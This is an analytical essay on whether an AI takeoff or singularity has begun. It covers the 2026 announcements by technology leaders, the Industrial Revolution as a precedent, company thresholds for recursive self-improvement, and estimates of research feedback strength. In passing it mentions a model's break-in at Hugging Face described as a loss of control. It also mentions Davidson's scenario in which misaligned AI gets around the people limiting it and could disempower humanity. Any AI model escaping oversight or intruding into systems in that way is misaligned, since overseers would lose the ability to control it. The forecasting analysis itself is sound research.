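Only exponentials look the same from every point when you rescale the vertical axis. Here is the hyperbolic curve *A* = 4/(4 − *t*), which reaches infinity at year 4, beside an exponential that doubles every two years.

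| Year | Exponential: growth over the next six months | Exponential: time to double | Hyperbolic: growth over the next six months | Hyperbolic: time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 2 years | 14% | 2 years |
| 1 | 19% | 2 years | 20% | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 19% | 2 years | 33% | 1 year |
| 3 | 19% | 2 years | 100% | 6 months |

On this hyperbola, each doubling takes half the remaining time. An observer who knew the formula and measured a doubling time of six months could work out that one year was left when that doubling began. But an observer who counted generations of AI models instead of months might see each generation improve on the last by the same factor, and miss that the generations were coming faster.

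A simple change in growth rate is also visible on a chart. If a quantity has been doubling every year and starts to double every four months, its line on a logarithmic chart has a corner at the date of the change, and rescaling the axes doesn't change that date. The quantity is 12% above its old trend after one month and 41% above it after three. So if an AI takeoff is a rise in the growth rate of AI progress, the self-similarity of exponentials does not show that the takeoff has no date.

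Kelly's essay conflates these cases. He criticizes a chart in Kurzweil's book called "Countdown to Singularity", which shows major events in the history of life and technology coming ever closer together. Both axes are logarithmic, and one measures the time before the present. Kelly points out that such a chart always makes the singularity seem to be happening now, and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one pointing to 1800. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart's line, which had stopped thirty years earlier, it pointed to the present.

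Franklin would probably have got that result if he had chosen his own events, since people remember more events from recent times than from distant ones. But with a fixed list of events and a real hyperbolic acceleration, the points would form a straight line only if the chart counted down to the right date. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated.

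Kurzweil accepted that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but said its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 connected machines in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, again in three doublings, and transformed the world. As with the flood and the levee, we date the change by what the network made possible at that size.

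Kurzweil also agreed with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". Quiroz-Gutierrez therefore draws too sharp a contrast between Altman's gradual change and the "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version. Both men expect smooth growth with transformative effects, but Altman says the singularity has started and Kurzweil puts it in 2045.

Years later, a reader of Kelly's newsletter raised a harder objection. In a phase transition, the underlying quantity changes smoothly, but the rules for how the parts work together change abruptly, so one could still happen even if no point on the curve has a special rate of change. Kelly conceded this and said that such a transition could come "any day now".

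Networks provide a mathematical example. If randomly chosen pairs among a million people are linked one pair at a time, the largest connected group contains well under 1% of the people after 450,000 links, about 18% after 550,000, and about 58% after 750,000. A giant group appears soon after the half-millionth link, even though the rate of linking stays the same. AI agents that work together might cross a similar threshold, although nobody has shown that they will.

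### The Industrial Revolution as a test

Kelly also claims that people inside a great transition can't perceive it, and this claim doesn't depend on charts. In his story, a caveman at the campfire announces that the group is talking with words, and the others have no idea what he means. The British Industrial Revolution, which Altman cites as a precedent for how people adapt to new jobs, is a better test of the claim because the people who lived through it left records.

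People living through the Industrial Revolution noticed different things depending on where they looked. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work. He famously illustrated productivity with a pin workshop, where most of the gain came from dividing up the labour, and he didn't foresee a long era of growth driven by machines. Thomas Malthus in 1798 and David Ricardo in 1817 still expected population growth and scarce land to hold down most people's living standards, although by then cotton mills had spread across Lancashire. But Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who estimated the nation's wealth, wrote in 1814 that he was astonished by how far British manufacturing had come in thirty years.

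People living through the Industrial Revolution could see that something extraordinary was happening in manufacturing, but the leading economists missed a lasting change in the growth of the whole economy. They had little chance of measuring it, because there were no national accounts and Britain held its first census only in 1801. The phrase "Industrial Revolution" became common in English after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884.

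Even in hindsight, a take-off can be hard to date. Around 1960 the economist Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to between 1783 and 1802. Estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole seemed to fit, with output growing by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% from 1801 to 1831, after well under 1% in the decades before. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut those figures to about 1.4% and 1.9%. Population was growing by roughly 1% a year or more, so income per person rose only slowly. On these numbers, growth accelerated over half a century or longer, rather than in the two decades Rostow described.

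Cotton was a large part of the reason. It grew very fast, and earlier measures of industrial output had given it too much weight. If one industry grows by 10% a year and everything else by 1%, the economy grows by 1.45% when that industry makes up 5% of the total, but by 2.8% when it makes up 20%. Other historians, including Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, replied that national averages don't show how radically work and whole regions changed.

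This history partly supports the gradual view. Almost nobody doubts that Britain industrialised, yet two centuries of evidence haven't produced an agreed starting date. But it counts against the idea that people inside a transition can't perceive it, since Colquhoun did by looking at the part of the economy that was changing fastest. For AI, that part would be AI research or software, and someone who waited instead for a change in national output would repeat Ricardo's mistake, even with better statistics than he had.

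### What the declarations of 2026 claim

Altman was one of several technology leaders who announced or forecast something of the kind during 2026. The latest announcements came after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said on 20 November that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced in a post that superintelligence had arrived (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). The same day Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was coming soon (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

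| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Claim | Sense of the claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Musk | A declaration similar to Altman's | Unclear | IBTimes UK |
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | AGI is in effect already here | Human-level AI, not a singularity | Shivam |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | An approach to something still ahead | Shivam |
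| 22 July | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | A period under way, probably of accelerating change | Shivam |
| 25 July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A gradual takeoff that has started | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 22 November | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Arrival of superintelligence | El Cronista |
| 22 November | Wang | Superintelligence is arriving soon | Arrival of superintelligence, still to come | Giella |

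Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. This is consistent with his claim about AGI, because machines could match people without improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Hassabis often appears in lists of people who think the singularity has begun, but he also called the progress of current AI agents a dress rehearsal, which suggests he thinks it is still to come.

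Musk's posts are harder to reconcile. If the singularity is a single moment, humanity can't have reached it in January, July and again in November. All three posts could be true if it is a period, but then the only new claim in November was about superintelligence, and Musk didn't say which system he meant.

Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* sets out Wang's argument. He considers proving the Riemann hypothesis the greatest intellectual feat in history, so he thinks a system that can do it must have enough raw intelligence for nearly every other field. Other work may still need specialised knowledge and context, but a lack of intelligence would no longer hold AI back. He concludes that AI will soon automate all of AI research.

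The proof's status was changing as people argued about it. Giella reported on 23 November that it was still unchecked, and four days later VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called it machine-verified. Even a correct proof supports only part of Wang's argument. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, but there is no such test for choosing a good research direction. Alpöge also says he guided Claude through the proof.

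Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that the supposed superintelligence still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Driving is also partly physical, so it is an imperfect counterexample to a claim about thinking. But LeCun is right that one extraordinary result doesn't establish superiority at nearly all cognitive work.

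VentureBeat wrote that this is not yet "a post-human Singularity", because humans still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". If that threshold isn't the singularity, it is hard to say what it is. This is a common weakness of the gradual view, which allows people to announce that a threshold has been crossed without naming it or saying what they would have expected to see afterward.

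### Whether rapid progress is enough

In July, Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it. He pointed out that Altman had recently said AI might do a "significant fraction" of his company's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

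Altman's best reply is that a process can start long before it finishes. Anyone should expect to see a "larval" loop, in which AI contributes some of the research, a couple of years before AI contributes most of it. Russell and Altman may therefore agree on every fact about OpenAI's labs. But if the loop stalled in 2027, Russell could say that the singularity had never happened, while Altman would have to say that we had been in it and it had stopped. Most people would find that odd, which suggests that saying we are "in the singularity" is partly a prediction about what comes next.

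Yampolskiy's objection is right if the singularity means an intelligence explosion, but if it means accelerating change, rapid progress is much of what the word describes. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way in this second sense, but he sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

Gary Marcus complains that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". As evidence that we aren't in the singularity yet, he cites employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, and the absence of the material abundance that Musk and others have promised. Altman can answer that he expects daily life to look normal at this stage. But if normal life and transformed life are both consistent with being in the singularity, neither is evidence for it.

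Marcus partly agrees with Altman. He doubts there will ever be a "single magic moment" that our descendants call the singularity, and thinks that if there is one, it won't come this decade. So people can reject the claim that the singularity has begun and still accept that it has no single moment.

The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), by Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, makes two objections. One is that current models can't improve themselves, because their internal settings are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face "learned nothing from what it did". This shows that a single model doesn't learn as it works, but the research loop doesn't require that, because one model can help build the next. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code for this, but reply that humans still start each round.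 The loop can still speed up, at least until the humans become the slowest part.

Their other objection is that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a stronger objection to Musk's announcement than to Altman's essay. If there is no single ladder, there is no single moment when machines overtake us, which is what a gradualist would expect. We can also measure whether AI research is getting faster without ranking humans and machines on one scale.

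Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would include AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. That is a stricter condition than Good or Vinge set. In principle, an intelligence explosion could happen in a laboratory where every system did exactly what its owners asked.

Of the people in Shivam's summary, only James Barrat agreed with Altman about the timing. His reason was the loss of control he saw in the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Altman describes a change that people can manage.

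### Who benefits from a looser definition

Some critics think the vagueness is deliberate. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues more broadly that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

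A loose definition could help OpenAI because investors hear that the singularity has begun, regulators hear that it is gentle, and no test can show that either message is wrong. Mowshowitz reads much of the essay as a request not to regulate the company. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, which takes the essay seriously and addresses readers who favour rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer".

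But a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false, and the incentives here are mixed. Altman made his July announcement days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when talk of the singularity was as likely to alarm regulators as to please investors. Wang works for a company trying to build superintelligence, yet he criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats it as inevitable. One of Altman's dated predictions has also held up well. He wrote in 2025 that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in July 2026 a mathematician used an Anthropic model to help find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades.

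Crowcroft's more interesting objection is that people have used tools to improve other tools since "the flint and iron age", and programmers have long done so with compilers, which translate code for machines to run. If any such help counts as recursive self-improvement, the takeoff began in the Stone Age and the term is no use for describing 2026. Kelly accepts something close to this when he says that intelligence, broadly defined to include evolution, has been bootstrapping itself all along. Altman needs a narrower test to make his claim about the present. Crowcroft suggests a possible one when he describes the point at which improvements in AI come "mainly" from AI working on itself. He thinks that point is slowly arriving. "Mainly" could mean more than half, which people could check if they agreed on how to count each contribution. Altman's "significant fraction" by March 2028 would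 need a number before anyone could check it.

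## The view that a takeoff can be recognised by a threshold set in advance

The fourth view is that people should choose a number for terms like Crowcroft's "mainly" and Altman's "significant fraction", which nobody can check without one. Musk can announce a singularity and Marcus can deny it because the word is vague, but many related events are less vague. Someone could pick one of those events, write down beforehand what would count as it happening, and watch for it.

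A threshold can be useful even when the change is gradual, as with drunkenness. People get drunk by degrees and judge their own condition badly, but a police officer with a breathalyser can tell whether a driver is over the legal limit. The limit is partly arbitrary, since nobody becomes dangerous at precisely that level. But because legislators fixed it in advance, the officer and the driver don't have to settle what "drunk" means at the roadside. People could likewise use a threshold for AI to date when it was crossed, even if the change was smooth before and after, but they couldn't use it to predict that date.

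AI companies already use thresholds like this for some dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous ability in advance. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

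So a company can recognise when its model has reached a threshold it set in advance. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and hacking is easier to test than research ability because a break-in either works or fails.

### What the proposed thresholds measure

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. As quoted by AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins, because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years ending then. Bostrom had earlier sorted takeoffs by length, from minutes to centuries, but applying his labels requires deciding when a takeoff starts and ends.

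The result of Christiano's test would come late. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, and people living through that would not need a test to know that something extraordinary was happening.

The test may also classify a gradual change as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to affect the total. A reply to the post uses a case in which AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was about 0.01, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those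 four years. With even slight growth in human output, that is a full doubling, and the test classifies the takeoff as slow.

If AI output grew tenfold every year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by about 12% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast even if the AI had improved smoothly. In this simple economy, the test mostly measures whether AI output more than triples each year.

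Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring ability instead. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he defines the length of a takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2022. Fixing the year is important because AI would never seem to get very far through a list that was continually updated to match what people still do. He thinks we may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, and people have since moved on to other work.

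Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives a 25% chance that this interval lasts less than a year and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three. If he counts only tasks in AI research, the chances fall to 10% and 30%. Like Chan and colleagues, he expects companies to automate AI research before most other work, so the interval for research starts earlier and lasts longer. He warns that all these numbers are still subject to change. The phrase "could readily" also makes the threshold hard to check, since it refers to what AI would be able to do in offices that haven't yet tried it.

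OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a threshold for AI research itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could introduce new ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in self-improvement. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, a lagging indicator, is an improvement as large as a generation of models, made in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may change.

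*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that nobody can measure this, and points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" is. It also argues that both indicators come too late. A superhuman research scientist can already do AI research better than anyone, and the other indicator is met only after months of very fast progress. If "several" means four, the company will have made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the threshold is met.

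Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a lower threshold, a doubling of the pace. In February 2026 Anthropic described this as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers weren't sure whether that meant doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' output. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. The changes it lists for the two later versions, up to May 2026, don't mention this definition.

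The two readings can differ widely. Suppose half of all progress comes from research and half from buying more chips. If researchers become twice as productive, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to become three times as productive.

Even with that settled, someone has to work out how much of a speedup AI caused, because progress could also double if a company spent far more on chips. That means estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out an earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

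The critics of OpenAI's wording would use a test that outsiders can run. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The critics want development to halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months.

| Threshold | What someone would measure | When it would be met |
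|---|---|---|
| Christiano's test | World output | After output has doubled within four years, or within one |
| Davidson's interval | Share of 2022's cognitive work that AI could do | Starts at 20%, perhaps years before firms use AI that widely, and ends at 100% |
| OpenAI's leading indicator | Whether an AI agent surpasses human research scientists | Once AI research may no longer need people |
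| OpenAI's lagging indicator | Time taken by each generation of models | Several months after progress reaches five times its 2024 pace |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Overall AI progress compared with 2018–2024 | When AI has doubled the pace |
| The critics' proposal | Length of task that AI completes half the time | At two months of skilled human work |

### The condition for the research loop to speed up

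Another possible threshold is the point at which the research loop begins to accelerate without further help. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The loop accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

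Economists write the same idea as an equation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of automated research labour, and suppose that

*A*′ = *k*·*A*^*p*·*L*^*q*,

where *A*′ is the improvement per year and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* describes how past progress affects further progress. It is low, or even negative, if good ideas are getting much harder to find. The exponent *q* describes how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

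With a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives *A*′ = *k*·*A*^(*p*+*q*), with a new constant *k*. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *k*·*A*^(*p*+*q*−1). This rises with *A* if *p* + *q* is greater than 1, and falls as *A* rises if *p* + *q* is less than 1.

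The feedback strength *r* expresses the same condition as a quantity researchers can estimate. Suppose *L* grows at a steady percentage rate, as human research effort roughly has. The growth rate of *A*, which is *k*·*A*^(*p*−1)·*L*^*q*, stays constant only if the rise in *L*^*q* offsets the fall in *A*^(*p*−1), which happens when *A* grows *q*/(1−*p*) times as fast as *L*. Cumulative effort doubles as often as *L* does, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings *r* = *q*/(1−*p*) doublings of efficiency. As long as *p* is below 1, *r* is greater than 1 exactly when *p* + *q* is greater than 1.

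If *q* is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is 1.35 times for *r* = 0.7 and 0.89 times for *r* = 1.2. The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes one month.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Months it takes, *r* = 0.7 | Total months, *r* = 0.7 | Months it takes, *r* = 1.2 | Total months, *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
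| 1st | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 4 | 1.35 | 2.3 | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| 3rd | 8 | 1.81 | 4.2 | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 4th | 16 | 2.44 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 5th | 32 | 3.28 | 9.9 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 0.35 | 6.3 |

The formula reaches infinity after about nine months if *r* = 1.2. If *r* = 0.7 it never does, but the software still becomes 32 times as efficient within ten months. Eth and Davidson think this 32-fold gain might roughly match the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from better and more numerous chips.

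A threshold based on pace can therefore give a different result from one based on feedback. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that full automation might at first cut this to a month or two. A company in the *r* = 0.7 column could meet Anthropic's threshold even though its progress was already slowing. In the *r* = 1.2 column, OpenAI's "several months" would be a long time to wait, because the software becomes 32 times as efficient in the first four months.

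### Estimates of the feedback strength

Researchers can estimate *r* while people still do most of the work, by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which the typical computer algorithm, applied to large problems, became 28% more efficient each year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Comparing the two rates gives an *r* of around 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

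They give more weight to work by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for learning from limited data in games, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers, so the estimates would be wrong if the average researcher became better or worse over the period.

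Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Software progress also gives AI new abilities, as well as reducing the computing power that existing ones need, and this could plausibly double *r* again. Their best guess for *r* is then about 1 to 4. But researchers achieved the historical gains while their computing power was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of computers.

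The answer depends heavily on those adjustments. Applying only the reduction for fixed hardware roughly halves the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 to about 0.7, and the loop slows down. The two upward adjustments raise the result above 1, but they rest more on judgement than on measurement.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a later estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Tom Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that a software loop would accelerate at about 50%. The plausible values lie both above and below 1, so nobody can yet say whether full automation would start an explosion.

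An *r* somewhat below 1 would still allow a burst of fast progress, and an *r* above 1 might not last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore estimates the size of the effect separately, giving about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. A summary of the paper puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20%.

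### Software, chips and factories

Assuming a fixed stock of computers is a simplification, because AI could also improve the hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. The first is the software loop described earlier, which is delayed mainly by the time it takes to train new models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of semiconductor companies, and factories then need many months to produce the new chips in large numbers. In the chip production loop, robots build the factories and mine the raw materials, and a new factory takes years to complete.

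They expect companies to automate these loops in that order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. This gives three types of intelligence explosion:

- A software intelligence explosion needs only better software, and could happen most suddenly.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs better software and better chip designs. Davidson and colleagues think there is a 75% chance that these two loops together would accelerate.
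- A full-stack intelligence explosion also needs AI and robots to produce more chips. They give a 90% chance of acceleration when all three loops run together.

The odds rise because hardware research has been very productive and because machines can build machines. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. And if robots can make everything that robots need, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, which gives an *r* of 1 even before their design improves. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*. The odds don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

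This complicates the choice of threshold. Suppose *r* for software is 0.7 and a company automates its research. Progress would jump and then slow for a year or two, and people watching only the software might conclude the danger had passed. An acceleration could still begin later in chip design or in factories. Davidson and colleagues don't set a threshold, and say any definition of how fast an intelligence explosion must be is "ultimately fairly arbitrary".

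### Would the loop run out of computing power or ideas?

Researchers also need computers for experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers could also learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But they accept that the objection has merit. Each past increase in computing power may have made new algorithms practical, and with fixed hardware those easy discoveries would stop.

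Training time is another limit, because software can't double every few days if every new model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could be used to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They conclude that training would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. Their conclusion depends on training times continuing to shrink, and as Ord showed, a loop with a fixed minimum time per turn has no critical time.

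Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises the broader objection that research has diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them.

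Diminishing returns alone don't stop the loop, since *r* already includes them. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows this better than drugs do. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. So research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which gives an *r* of about 5.

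He makes a stronger point when he says that growth has to continue over many orders of magnitude, since a good record so far can't show that it will. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of computers allows, but they see no reason to expect that limit to be just above human level. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion before reaching it, which they equate with roughly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

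Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to efficiency. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. Suppose every doubling of efficiency adds the same number of points to some measure of ability. If the doublings come faster and faster, so do the points, and the condition for acceleration is unchanged. But the total gain is far smaller than it would be if ability grew in proportion to efficiency, because a thousandfold improvement in efficiency is only about ten doublings. An *r* above 1 might therefore show that AI progress was accelerating without showing that superintelligence was close.

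### A loop that tightens by degrees

The formula for *r* assumes that AI does all of the research, but companies will automate it piece by piece. Thorstad points out that if you can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. By the same reasoning, if AI does a share *f* of the research in no time and people divide themselves among the remaining tasks, research goes 1/(1−*f*) times as fast. That is 1.25 times at 20%, twice at half, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Davidson's guesses are similar, at about 1.3 times for 20% and 1.8 times for 40%. The speedup rises much more steeply as *f* approaches 100%, but it has no jump below full automation.

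Partial automation also makes it harder to notice when feedback takes over. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises total research labour by *s*%, where *s* is close to 0 when people do nearly everything and 1 when AI does. The loop then accelerates by itself when *s*·*r* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.2, that happens when *s* passes 0.83. Nobody would notice the change on the day, as in the earlier case where halvings began to take 1% less time each instead of 1% more, especially because research would already have been speeding up for years while AI took over more tasks.

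Davidson and colleagues suggest measuring this transition by comparing what extra AI labour adds to progress with what extra human labour adds. The transition would start when AI's effect passes a tenth of the human one and end when it passes nine tenths. They call the exact points arbitrary and say the transition could take from months to decades.

Someone who favours thresholds can accept all of this, since the legal alcohol limit for drivers was also chosen without finding a point where drunkenness suddenly increases. But drivers sober up within hours, so a slightly different limit would change little. If AI takes ten years to go from doing a tenth of the research to doing nine tenths, two reasonable thresholds could give dates several years apart.

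### Output may move last

World output avoids most of these problems, because statisticians already measure it and no company controls the figures. But Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. He thinks firms would take around ten years to use it for most of those tasks, because habits, regulation and caution would slow them down. He gives a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds even $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which he equates with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

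If that happened, people could pass Kokotajlo's point of no return while the growth figures still looked ordinary. Davidson adds that if AI systems did not share human goals, their effect on the world might rise suddenly once they could get around the people limiting their use. People would then get the result of Christiano's test too late to act on it. The test is still suitable for settling arguments about the shape of a takeoff, but it is a poor way to warn people of one.

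An earlier alarm has to use evidence from inside AI companies, and each company currently sets its own threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international technical standards. These would include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), national governments would decide whether to write the standards into law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. Companies and governments had not yet agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

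## Whether the measurements of 2026 can show a takeoff, and how late

The four views disagree about whether AI research already feeds back into itself strongly enough to accelerate, and whether the data would reveal an acceleration while people could still use the knowledge. Measurements could help settle both points. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own research, and in November METR published an outside study of Anthropic's.

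### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it rated none of it as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

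Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everyone moved to the remaining work, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

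OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. One of its charts, which the programmer Willison (2026) describes, tracks how much the median OpenAI researcher spends on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. Daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. So researchers used far more AI, but the chart doesn't measure how much more they discovered. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

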